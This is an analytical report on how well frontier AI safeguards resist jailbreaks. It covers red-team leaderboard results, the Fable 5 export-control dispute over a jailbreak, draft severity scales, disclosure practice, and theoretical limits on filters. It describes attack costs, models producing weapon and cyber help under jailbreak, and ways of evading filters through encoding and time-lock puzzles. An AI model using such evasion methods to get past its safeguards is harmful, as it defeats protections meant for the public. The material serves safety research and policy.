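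AISI has tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, and Constitutional Classifiers for Anthropic. It found ways to break both companies' safeguards, reported them and helped with the repairs. Customers benefited because the developers could repair some weaknesses before criminals found them. But AISI had broken every model it had tested by the time of the talk, and Davies thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

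In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated technique had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

Davies attributed most of the fortyfold increase to deliberate work by developers, such as adding classifiers and training models to resist attacks. He found little support for the theory that models will become robust as they become more intelligent, because they will recognize when somebody is trying to manipulate them. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models that did better on difficult science questions were somewhat harder to break, but the effect was small compared with the fortyfold increase.

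So a company can't assume its next model will be safer just because it is more capable. Unless the company also improves the safeguards, the model may become more useful to an attacker faster than it becomes harder to break.

### A universal jailbreak for $58

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from four developers in the same way, which makes it the best evidence on how the companies differ. FAR.AI, the AI safety organization behind the leaderboard, ran the tests in late June and mid-July 2026 and paid for the queries.

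FAR.AI used 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and half expressed harmful intent more openly. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

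FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of widely accessible techniques. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The results for the four newest models were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
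| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, as were almost half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so Anthropic and OpenAI's advantage was not limited to their newest models.

These differences are far too large to be due to sampling error. They also fit Davies's explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had by then spent more than a year developing layered safeguards for their products. Timm and colleagues argue that other developers could block these attacks with already public methods.

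The dollar figures cover the price of queries for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, and exclude the skilled work that went into building it. An expert, or anyone with similar software, might be able to break Grok 4.5 for $58, but a beginner couldn't expect to.

FAR.AI could calculate only a minimum cost for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is 95% confident that, if one exists for either model in a given subject, finding it by the same kind of search would cost at least $14,200. This number mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched without success, so the real cost could be far higher. If the real cost is close to the minimum, a team with millions of dollars could easily afford it.

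FAR.AI also left out automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because they cost more to run. Timm and colleagues think such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Passing FAR.AI's test shows that a model can resist cheap, common attacks, which two of the four newest models could not do.

The headline figures for Grok and Gemini do not include biological weapons, the subject developers have given the most attention. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model, but it found them in the other four subjects. The biology safeguards are probably working to some extent, but FAR.AI's graders may also have missed some successful attacks. When checked against human judgments, the graders missed 20 of 60 successful biology attacks. If they missed a third of the answers from a perfect biology jailbreak, it would score only about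 67% and usually fall below the 75% cutoff for a universal jailbreak.

Faulty grading can't be the whole explanation. FAR.AI used the same graders for both models and found ten universal biology jailbreaks among the expert's attacks on the older Grok 4.3, but none among those on Grok 4.5. In each of the other subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer seems to have improved the protection against biological weapons without making the model more robust in general.

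FAR.AI tested Fable 5 on biology in mid-July, a few weeks before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology classifier. The leaderboard measures only robustness, so a developer can do well on it partly by refusing legitimate customer questions. The July result therefore can't show how robust the more useful August version would have been.

Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests. A model that is very easy to jailbreak could therefore meet a limit on how many restricted questions it answers, such as xAI's limit of 1 in 20, if the developer tested it without attacking it.

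FAR.AI's grading, like Anthropic's rubric, did not establish whether the instructions were accurate enough to help someone. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers much worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, which would make each successful jailbreak more dangerous.

### Why the results disagree

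The main tests differed in who ran them and in what the testers counted as a universal jailbreak:

| Test | Run by | Paid for by | Requirement for a universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier prototype | Anthropic and HackerOne | Anthropic | Detailed answers to all ten questions | None |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | One technique for all eight questions | One, plus one borderline |
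| Final classifier design | Anthropic and HackerOne | Anthropic | Passing answers to all eight questions | None |
| Fable 5 public bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access to a wide range of cyber capabilities | None |
| AISI's expert tests | AISI | UK government | Consistent, accurate help with a harmful process | In every model tested by the time of Davies's talk |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | FAR.AI | Success on 75% of requests in one subject | 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by random search, none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |

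Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a universal jailbreak. The high-risk attack on Anthropic's final design produced passing answers to at least six of the eight questions, or 75%. It would probably count as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's rule, and it meets Cunningham and colleagues' general definition, which requires only a majority. Anthropic can say that nobody found a universal jailbreak only because it required answers to all eight.

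A small change in how many questions a technique must work on can greatly affect a contest's result. Suppose a technique has an independent 90% chance of working on each question. With one try per question, it will work on at least six of eight questions about 96% of the time, but on all eight only 43% of the time. With ten questions, the chance of a perfect score falls to 35%. Real testers can try again, which narrows the gap, but a contest that requires a perfect score will still miss some techniques that would be very useful to a criminal.

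Public claims of success are even harder to compare. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A company's report of no universal jailbreak may be true even if someone has posted a genuine forbidden answer online. Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

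The type of harm tested can matter just as much. Davies said that his team needed about five hours to break one model's protection against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer can therefore report strong results for biological weapons while users still get the same model to produce other content it should refuse.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reported 1,315 harmful completions from Opus 4.8 in about 67,000 automated attempts and 620 from Fable 5 in about 66,000. The harms ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation, with no separate category for CBRN weapons. A panel of AI models judged the completions, and each one counted as a success even if the attack worked only once, so the totals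 can't be compared with the number of universal jailbreaks in another test.

In Franco's breakdown by subject, only six of Fable 5's 620 harmful completions concerned cybersecurity, compared with 289 of the 1,315 from Opus 4.8. This is to be expected, because Anthropic had concentrated Fable 5's protections on cybersecurity, among other subjects. However, the study did not measure how much the company's filters contributed to the difference, and the model itself may have refused more often.

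In most of the tests, attackers could also keep trying without having their accounts closed, which ordinary customers may not be able to do. Participants in Anthropic's bounty could continue after the classifiers had blocked them many times. Cunningham and colleagues used frequent refusals to identify genuine red-teamers, counting only queries from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. On the public product, that many refusals could lead Anthropic to investigate the account.

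FAR.AI sent 60,000 forbidden requests to each model in its first round alone. An ordinary customer who did this should be easy to notice, and the developer might suspend the account before the search found anything. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 excludes the cost of replacing closed accounts. An attacker can open new accounts or steal someone else's, so suspensions won't stop everyone, but they make a long search slower and more expensive.

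The attackers' skill and access also differed. A bounty hunter may have only a few evenings and a list of questions, while AISI's experts attack models professionally and have had help from the developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary arrangement that let government testers examine its systems at several stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers also received non-public configurations, internal security information and data about the classifiers.

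Most criminals would not have the extra information that AISI's testers had, so AISI's times probably underestimate how long an equally skilled outsider would need to get past the safeguards. Testing with this information still helps to find weaknesses before somebody else does. It also gives some idea of what might happen if an employee leaked details of the safeguards or an attacker worked them out over several months.

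Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can end it. eWeek reported that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which was released to the public. AISI could still test the public version afterwards, but by then attackers could already exploit any weakness it found.

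## How serious must a jailbreak be to count as a failure?

AI companies and governments have not agreed on an answer. In June 2026, the US government thought a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was dangerous enough to restrict the model, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users. Anthropic thought the finding was minor because weaker models could produce the same results. No independent body had the job of deciding who was right. Developers have since drafted scales for rating jailbreaks, but the ratings depend mostly on one judgment, which the developer usually makes.

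### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it, but the company told SecurityWeek that the hacker had overcome only the model's own refusals. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Under this definition, a bypass that yields nothing dangerous doesn't count as a jailbreak. By the end of the month Anthropic was using the word more broadly, and described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as "minor".

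A report from Amazon had much greater consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud business, AWS. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model and reached abilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

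The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the findings. The agency replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A source at Anthropic described the day differently, telling Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat.

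Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

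### The government's case

Officials argued that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards would be alarming even if the first people to use it found nothing important.

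The administration also objected to how Anthropic responded. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, claimed Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

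The Commerce Department has said little publicly about its evidence. At a congressional hearing in July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

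CAISI's conclusions are known mainly from Anthropic, which is not a neutral source. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the body that Kessler cited thought well even of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, since strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

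Amazon has avoided the question of severity in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. After the controls ended, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections. She praised the latest guardrails but did not say how dangerous the original finding was.

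### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main defense is that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. They had used the bypass to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

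Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it. She considered the results the kind of ordinary defensive work that AI models should support. Anthropic had given her the report, but she said it was not paying her, according to the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

Withdrawing a model does little to stop attackers if several other available models can produce the same result. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Many models could find those flaws. The technique could still have been more dangerous than Amazon's examples if it also exposed harder flaws, and someone would have to try it on flaws that weaker models miss to find out.

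Anthropic also describes the behavior as a borderline case within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That seems right for finding easy vulnerabilities but less so for the exploit, because Anthropic's later explanation of Fable 5's safeguards lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it expects to block. In its first public statement about the suspension, Anthropic had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit.

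The word "narrow" can also mislead. Anthropic called the finding narrow because it unlocked one kind of behavior, but some kinds of behavior matter more than others. Herzog wrote that Amazon, Anthropic and their partners all agreed that the guardrails' most important objective was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". A jailbreak that unlocked only that ability would defeat the main purpose of the cyber safeguards, even if the model still refused to write ransomware or phishing emails. There is no public evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked it.

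### Did the government demand perfection?

Anthropic warned that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* similarly argued that a rule against any jailbreak would leave almost nothing on the market.

Officials later described a narrower complaint. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic had earlier set itself a similar requirement to repair jailbreaks rapidly. A developer can meet this standard if someone shows it what to repair. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence,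 although it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision.

The two sides even disagree about whether the government approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios. One administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, since Anthropic had said publicly that jailbreaks were likely, but any developer that releases a powerful model knows one could happen.

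Anthropic's responsible scaling policy could not have settled the dispute, because it sets no threshold for cyberattacks. The government had no published standard for judging severity either. Several members of Congress objected to how the government was making policy. Representative Gregory Meeks, for example, complained that it made major decisions through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

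### The return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risks that they would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

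The most visible change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would do against a variation designed to avoid it. Anthropic also says that when the technique gets through, the answers lack the detail an attacker would need.

Anthropic had argued that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, but it fixed the bypass by training a classifier to block that work, and accepted more false positives in ordinary programming. Moussouris had warned that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Exaggerating a jailbreak's severity therefore also does harm, because people who defend software lose a useful tool while attackers can switch to another model.

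### A scale from 0 to 4

Security specialists rate ordinary software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic had been developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, through which it gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models for defensive work.

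The draft is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
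- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores zero.

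The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

An assessor can't lower the provisional level but can raise it if the danger seems greater than the numbers indicate, for instance because the developer has no quick repair or because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

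The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cybersecurity. It uses much the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, so developers hardly have a common standard yet.

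To get the forum's top score for scope, a technique must work in at least two unrelated categories of cyber operations without being redesigned. A technique that found flaws in any program but did nothing else would probably fall short of that score. Its capability gain could still be very high, which is one reason to score that separately from scope.

### Scoring two jailbreaks

Two cases show how much the result of applying Anthropic's draft depends on the assessor. The first is Amazon's finding. The second is a hypothetical universal jailbreak for biology that someone posts online, which requires adapting the draft somewhat because it covers only cyberattacks.

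| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Universal biology jailbreak posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, possibly much higher on the government's view | High if the model gives expert guidance that other tools don't |
| Breadth | Above zero, but its full reach is unclear | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high for simple flaws | High for getting answers, low for making a weapon |
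| Discoverability | Low while confidential, high if others would easily find it | Full marks |
| Likely result | CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence | CJS-4 or close to it, unless its capability gain is low |

The severity rating of Amazon's finding depends mostly on its score for capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same, that score is zero and the assessor ignores the other criteria. But an assessor who gives even one point for capability gain has to add the other three scores, two of which could be high. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore raise the finding by more than one level.

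Discoverability is also ambiguous. Only Amazon, the government and Anthropic may have known the technique at first, which suggests a low score. But Anthropic's officials called the jailbreak "relatively simple", and the draft gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public". A jailbreak's simplicity can therefore make it more severe, even if it sounds less impressive.

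The capability gain from the universal biology jailbreak depends on what information the model can provide. Although the jailbreak seems an obvious emergency, the gain would be low for a model that can provide no more than a textbook. It would be much higher for Fable 5.

Even then, the answers have to be reliable. Anthropic's draft assigns a lower capability gain if a user needs expertise to tell good output from bad. An expert might easily ignore three bad answers out of four, but the beginner in the earlier example might follow a bad one and fail. An assessor would need evidence about how beginners use the answers, and such evidence is scarce.

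Ease of weaponization is the hardest criterion to transfer to biology. A model can write code that someone runs immediately, but a person with biological instructions still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The draft defines this criterion partly by the effort needed to produce a working attack and partly by the user's skill with language models. If a biological jailbreak worked by copying and pasting, an assessor could reasonably rate its ease of weaponization low because the attack would still take a lot of effort, or high because the user would need little skill with language models.

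### A baseline that keeps moving

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when the assessor rates the jailbreak. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

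This makes sense for an old vulnerability, which defenders have had years to fix. It is less reassuring for general help with attacks, where the danger can rise gradually. Suppose an amateur has a 5% chance of carrying out some attack, and each new generation of models, once jailbroken, adds five percentage points. An assessor who compares each jailbroken model only with the previous generation will report a gain of five points every time, even though the amateur's chance will have risen to 30% after five generations.

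A moving baseline could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If answers from an easily jailbroken model such as Grok 4.5 count as widely available, a jailbreak that gets the same answers from a better-protected model scores zero. The developer of the better-protected model would then have less reason to repair its safeguards, and so would the next developer.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy uses the best AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. If the company used the jailbreak scale for biology without changing the scale's baseline, a jailbreak could score zero even though the help it gave would count towards a capability threshold.

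A fixed baseline has its own problem. As the Fable 5 case illustrates, blocking something that many other models will do can inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone dangerous. A rating could avoid both problems by giving two figures, one relative to today's tools and the other to those of a fixed year. The first would help a developer decide what to repair now, and the second would show whether the overall danger was rising.

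### When narrow jailbreaks add up

A narrow jailbreak is more worrying if other people have found narrow jailbreaks for the other steps of a project, because it looks harmless partly on the assumption that an attacker would get stuck at the next step. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each new jailbreak gets the model's help with one of them at random. An attacker would need about 29 jailbreaks on average to get help with all ten, because many would repeat a step already covered. But six or seven would usually cover about half the steps, and someone with a little expertise might manage the rest alone.

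Repairs make it harder to assemble a collection of low-rated jailbreaks, since a developer may fix the early ones before anyone finds the later ones. Using many different techniques also gives the developer's monitoring more chances to detect an attack. But if a developer leaves low-rated jailbreaks open, they could add up to a serious weakness that no single report would reveal.

Anthropic's draft partly deals with this problem by letting an assessor raise a jailbreak's level if it combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk. But the assessor has to know about the other findings, and a developer won't know about jailbreaks that attackers keep private.

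### Developers mark their own work

Under Anthropic's rule, nobody can lower a jailbreak's provisional level, but the developer can still choose the scores that produce that level. A developer that wants a low rating can get one by scoring the capability gain as zero.

The rating may also affect how quickly the developer acts. Anthropic has promised to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks immediately, but only after confirming their severity. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that Amazon's finding was minor at most, but observes that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry.

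Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, have both reported jailbreaks to developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they argue that developers have an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. They also complain that companies grade jailbreaks by different and mostly secret rules, so a finding that one company considers critical may seem minor to another.

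They support Anthropic's draft scale but want stronger checks on how developers use it. Developers would publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and researchers could appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Scores would still depend on judgment, but consistently lenient grading would be easier to spot.

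### Nowhere to report it

A system for rating jailbreaks is of little use if nobody receives the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address that xAI's bug bounty gave for such findings. He included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given detailed guidance on making a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies had bounty programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers first had to be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from discussing jailbreaks outside the program without permission, even fixed ones. It was also unclear whether a researcher could warn another company if the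 same technique worked on its model.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because anyone can use a working biology jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. But they object to agreements that also keep secret that a jailbreak exists, or how long the company took to fix it, because then neither governments nor customers can tell how often safeguards fail.

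Google says that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products instead of a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, since its quick repairs work best against attacks similar to the original. Even if a repair takes years, a company benefits from knowing what to repair. The reporting buttons only mark individual bad answers, so researchers can't use them to explain a technique that produces hundreds of them.

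Anthropic opened a more permissive program for Fable 5 after the suspension. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, though the program doesn't pay for reports. Reporters can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish the finding once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Anthropic's weapons bounty remains confidential, but accepted participants can submit reports at any time, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

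Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about cybersecurity because the government had put it under pressure, which is plausible given the timing. But cybersecurity also differs from biology in that when a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's maintainers can often fix it, whereas no one can issue a patch that protects people from a pathogen. This could justify keeping the contents of a biology report secret for longer, but not ignoring reports or hiding how many there were.

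The paper's longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments, and allow publication after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, but it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

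A clearinghouse could have tested Amazon's technique on harder vulnerabilities and told both sides whether the technique gave attackers anything new. It would have needed technical staff, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a way to work very quickly, because only about a day passed between Amazon's calls to officials and the suspension.

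## Can resistance to determined attackers be guaranteed?

No developer has found a way to guarantee resistance to determined attackers, and Anthropic says that it can't. Red-teaming can only limit how often attackers like the testers are likely to succeed, and mathematical arguments suggest that no filter can be perfect while the model behind it stays useful. Developers can still try to make misuse so slow, expensive and short-lived that few people manage it. This is a fairly good defence against a beginner who needs months of help with a biological weapon, but a poor one against someone who needs a single reply or has their own copy of the model.

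### What 1,700 hours without a success prove

Bounty participants attacked Anthropic's final classifier design for about 1,700 hours, and none of them got passing answers to all eight questions. To see what this implies, suppose that attackers succeed at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no success in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no successes falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A rate higher than 3/T would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/T as the 95% upper bound on the rate.

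For 1,700 hours, the bound is 3/1,700, or about one success per 570 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but this test can't establish that. If attackers put in 100,000 hours of equal effort after the release, the test result is compatible with an average of up to about 176 successes. Ten thousand curious people spending ten hours each would add up to 100,000 hours.

The upper bound on the success rate is higher for slightly less complete jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues reported one technique that got passing answers to at least six of the eight questions. One success in 1,700 hours gives an upper bound of about one success per 360 hours, or nearly 280 per 100,000 hours.

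A company could lower these figures by testing longer, but not by enough. To show with the same confidence that 100,000 hours of attacks would produce less than one success on average, it would need about 300,000 hours of testing with no successes. That is a year of full-time work for 150 people, and the company would probably have replaced the model before they finished.

Even these bounds assume that future attackers will resemble the testers, and that assumption failed for Anthropic's previous design. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without getting all eight answers, which by the same reasoning limits their success rate to about one in 190,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers with automated tools then found universal jailbreaks for it, so the bound did not apply to them, though it may have been accurate for the bounty participants.

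The formula also counts 1,700 people working for one hour each the same as one person working for 1,700 hours. But the one attack that got all eight answers past the exchange classifier took its inventor 100 hours. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours to find, and every participant gives up after 20, no number of participants will find it. Attackers also learn from each other, and a contest held in December can't test a technique invented the following March.

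### Is a perfect filter possible?

Most of the theoretical work so far suggests that a proof can't provide a guarantee either, although each result depends on assumptions that deployed systems only partly meet.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models protected only by their own training. They described a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

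P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the user has typed anything, and β measures how strongly each sentence can distinguish the bad component from the good one. Safety training makes α small, but a language model adapts to the text it is given, so a prompt can shift the balance between the components. Roughly, the odds in favor of the bad component start at α and can grow by a factor of e^β with each sentence, so they can become even after ln(1/α)/β sentences.

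Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero and the two components stay distinguishable, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. For the Llama models they studied, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which puts the even point between one and six sentences. Training that makes bad behavior very rare, but not impossible, therefore gives surprisingly little protection. Making the bad component a million times less likely would raise ln(1/α) by only about 14, so an attacker would need at most three more sentences.

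Deployed models almost certainly meet the condition that α is above zero, because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. It is less clear that they divide neatly into two components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a real model, so they trained separate models as stand-ins, and they tested traits such as agreeableness, not help with weapons. Their theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt that must exist under the theorem, or the answer to it. The result helps explain why refusal training fails, but little follows from it about a system with several layers.

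*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) analyzes filters using Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about the limits of computation. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program does something forbidden. A model that writes code can produce any of those programs, so no filter can judge all its output correctly.

The theorem strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, as the researchers acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake in either direction. A cautious filter can block every program it can't verify, but it will then block some honest programmers' work too. Antivirus companies face the same limitation and still sell useful products.

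Glukhov and colleagues' other argument applies to real computers. If a model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, a filter that checks only the model's output cannot rule out that an innocent text encodes a forbidden one. The filter would have to block everything to guarantee that no forbidden answer gets through.

This argument depends on a model that can apply any disguise accurately and a filter that looks only at the answer. Current systems don't fully meet either condition. Disguises can make a model's answers much worse, as Anthropic found with Opus 4, and Anthropic's newer safeguards look at more than the answer. Glukhov and colleagues said their strict result does not cover filters that also read the question. They did not consider filters that read the model's internal activity, although they doubted that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such filters.

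A more recent result, which is harder to get around, concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, a cryptographic tool that hides a message so that recovering it takes a fixed amount of computation, however many machines share the work. A model may be able to do that computation when a faster filter can't.

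The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter uses much less computing than the model. This is normal, because companies don't want to pay for a second model as large as the first. Anthropic's classifiers are an example.
- The filter can't see inside the model. This is true of most separate classifiers but not of Anthropic's probe.
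- The model behaves in the special way that the proof requires. The theorem says that such models exist, and doesn't say that Claude or GPT is one of them.

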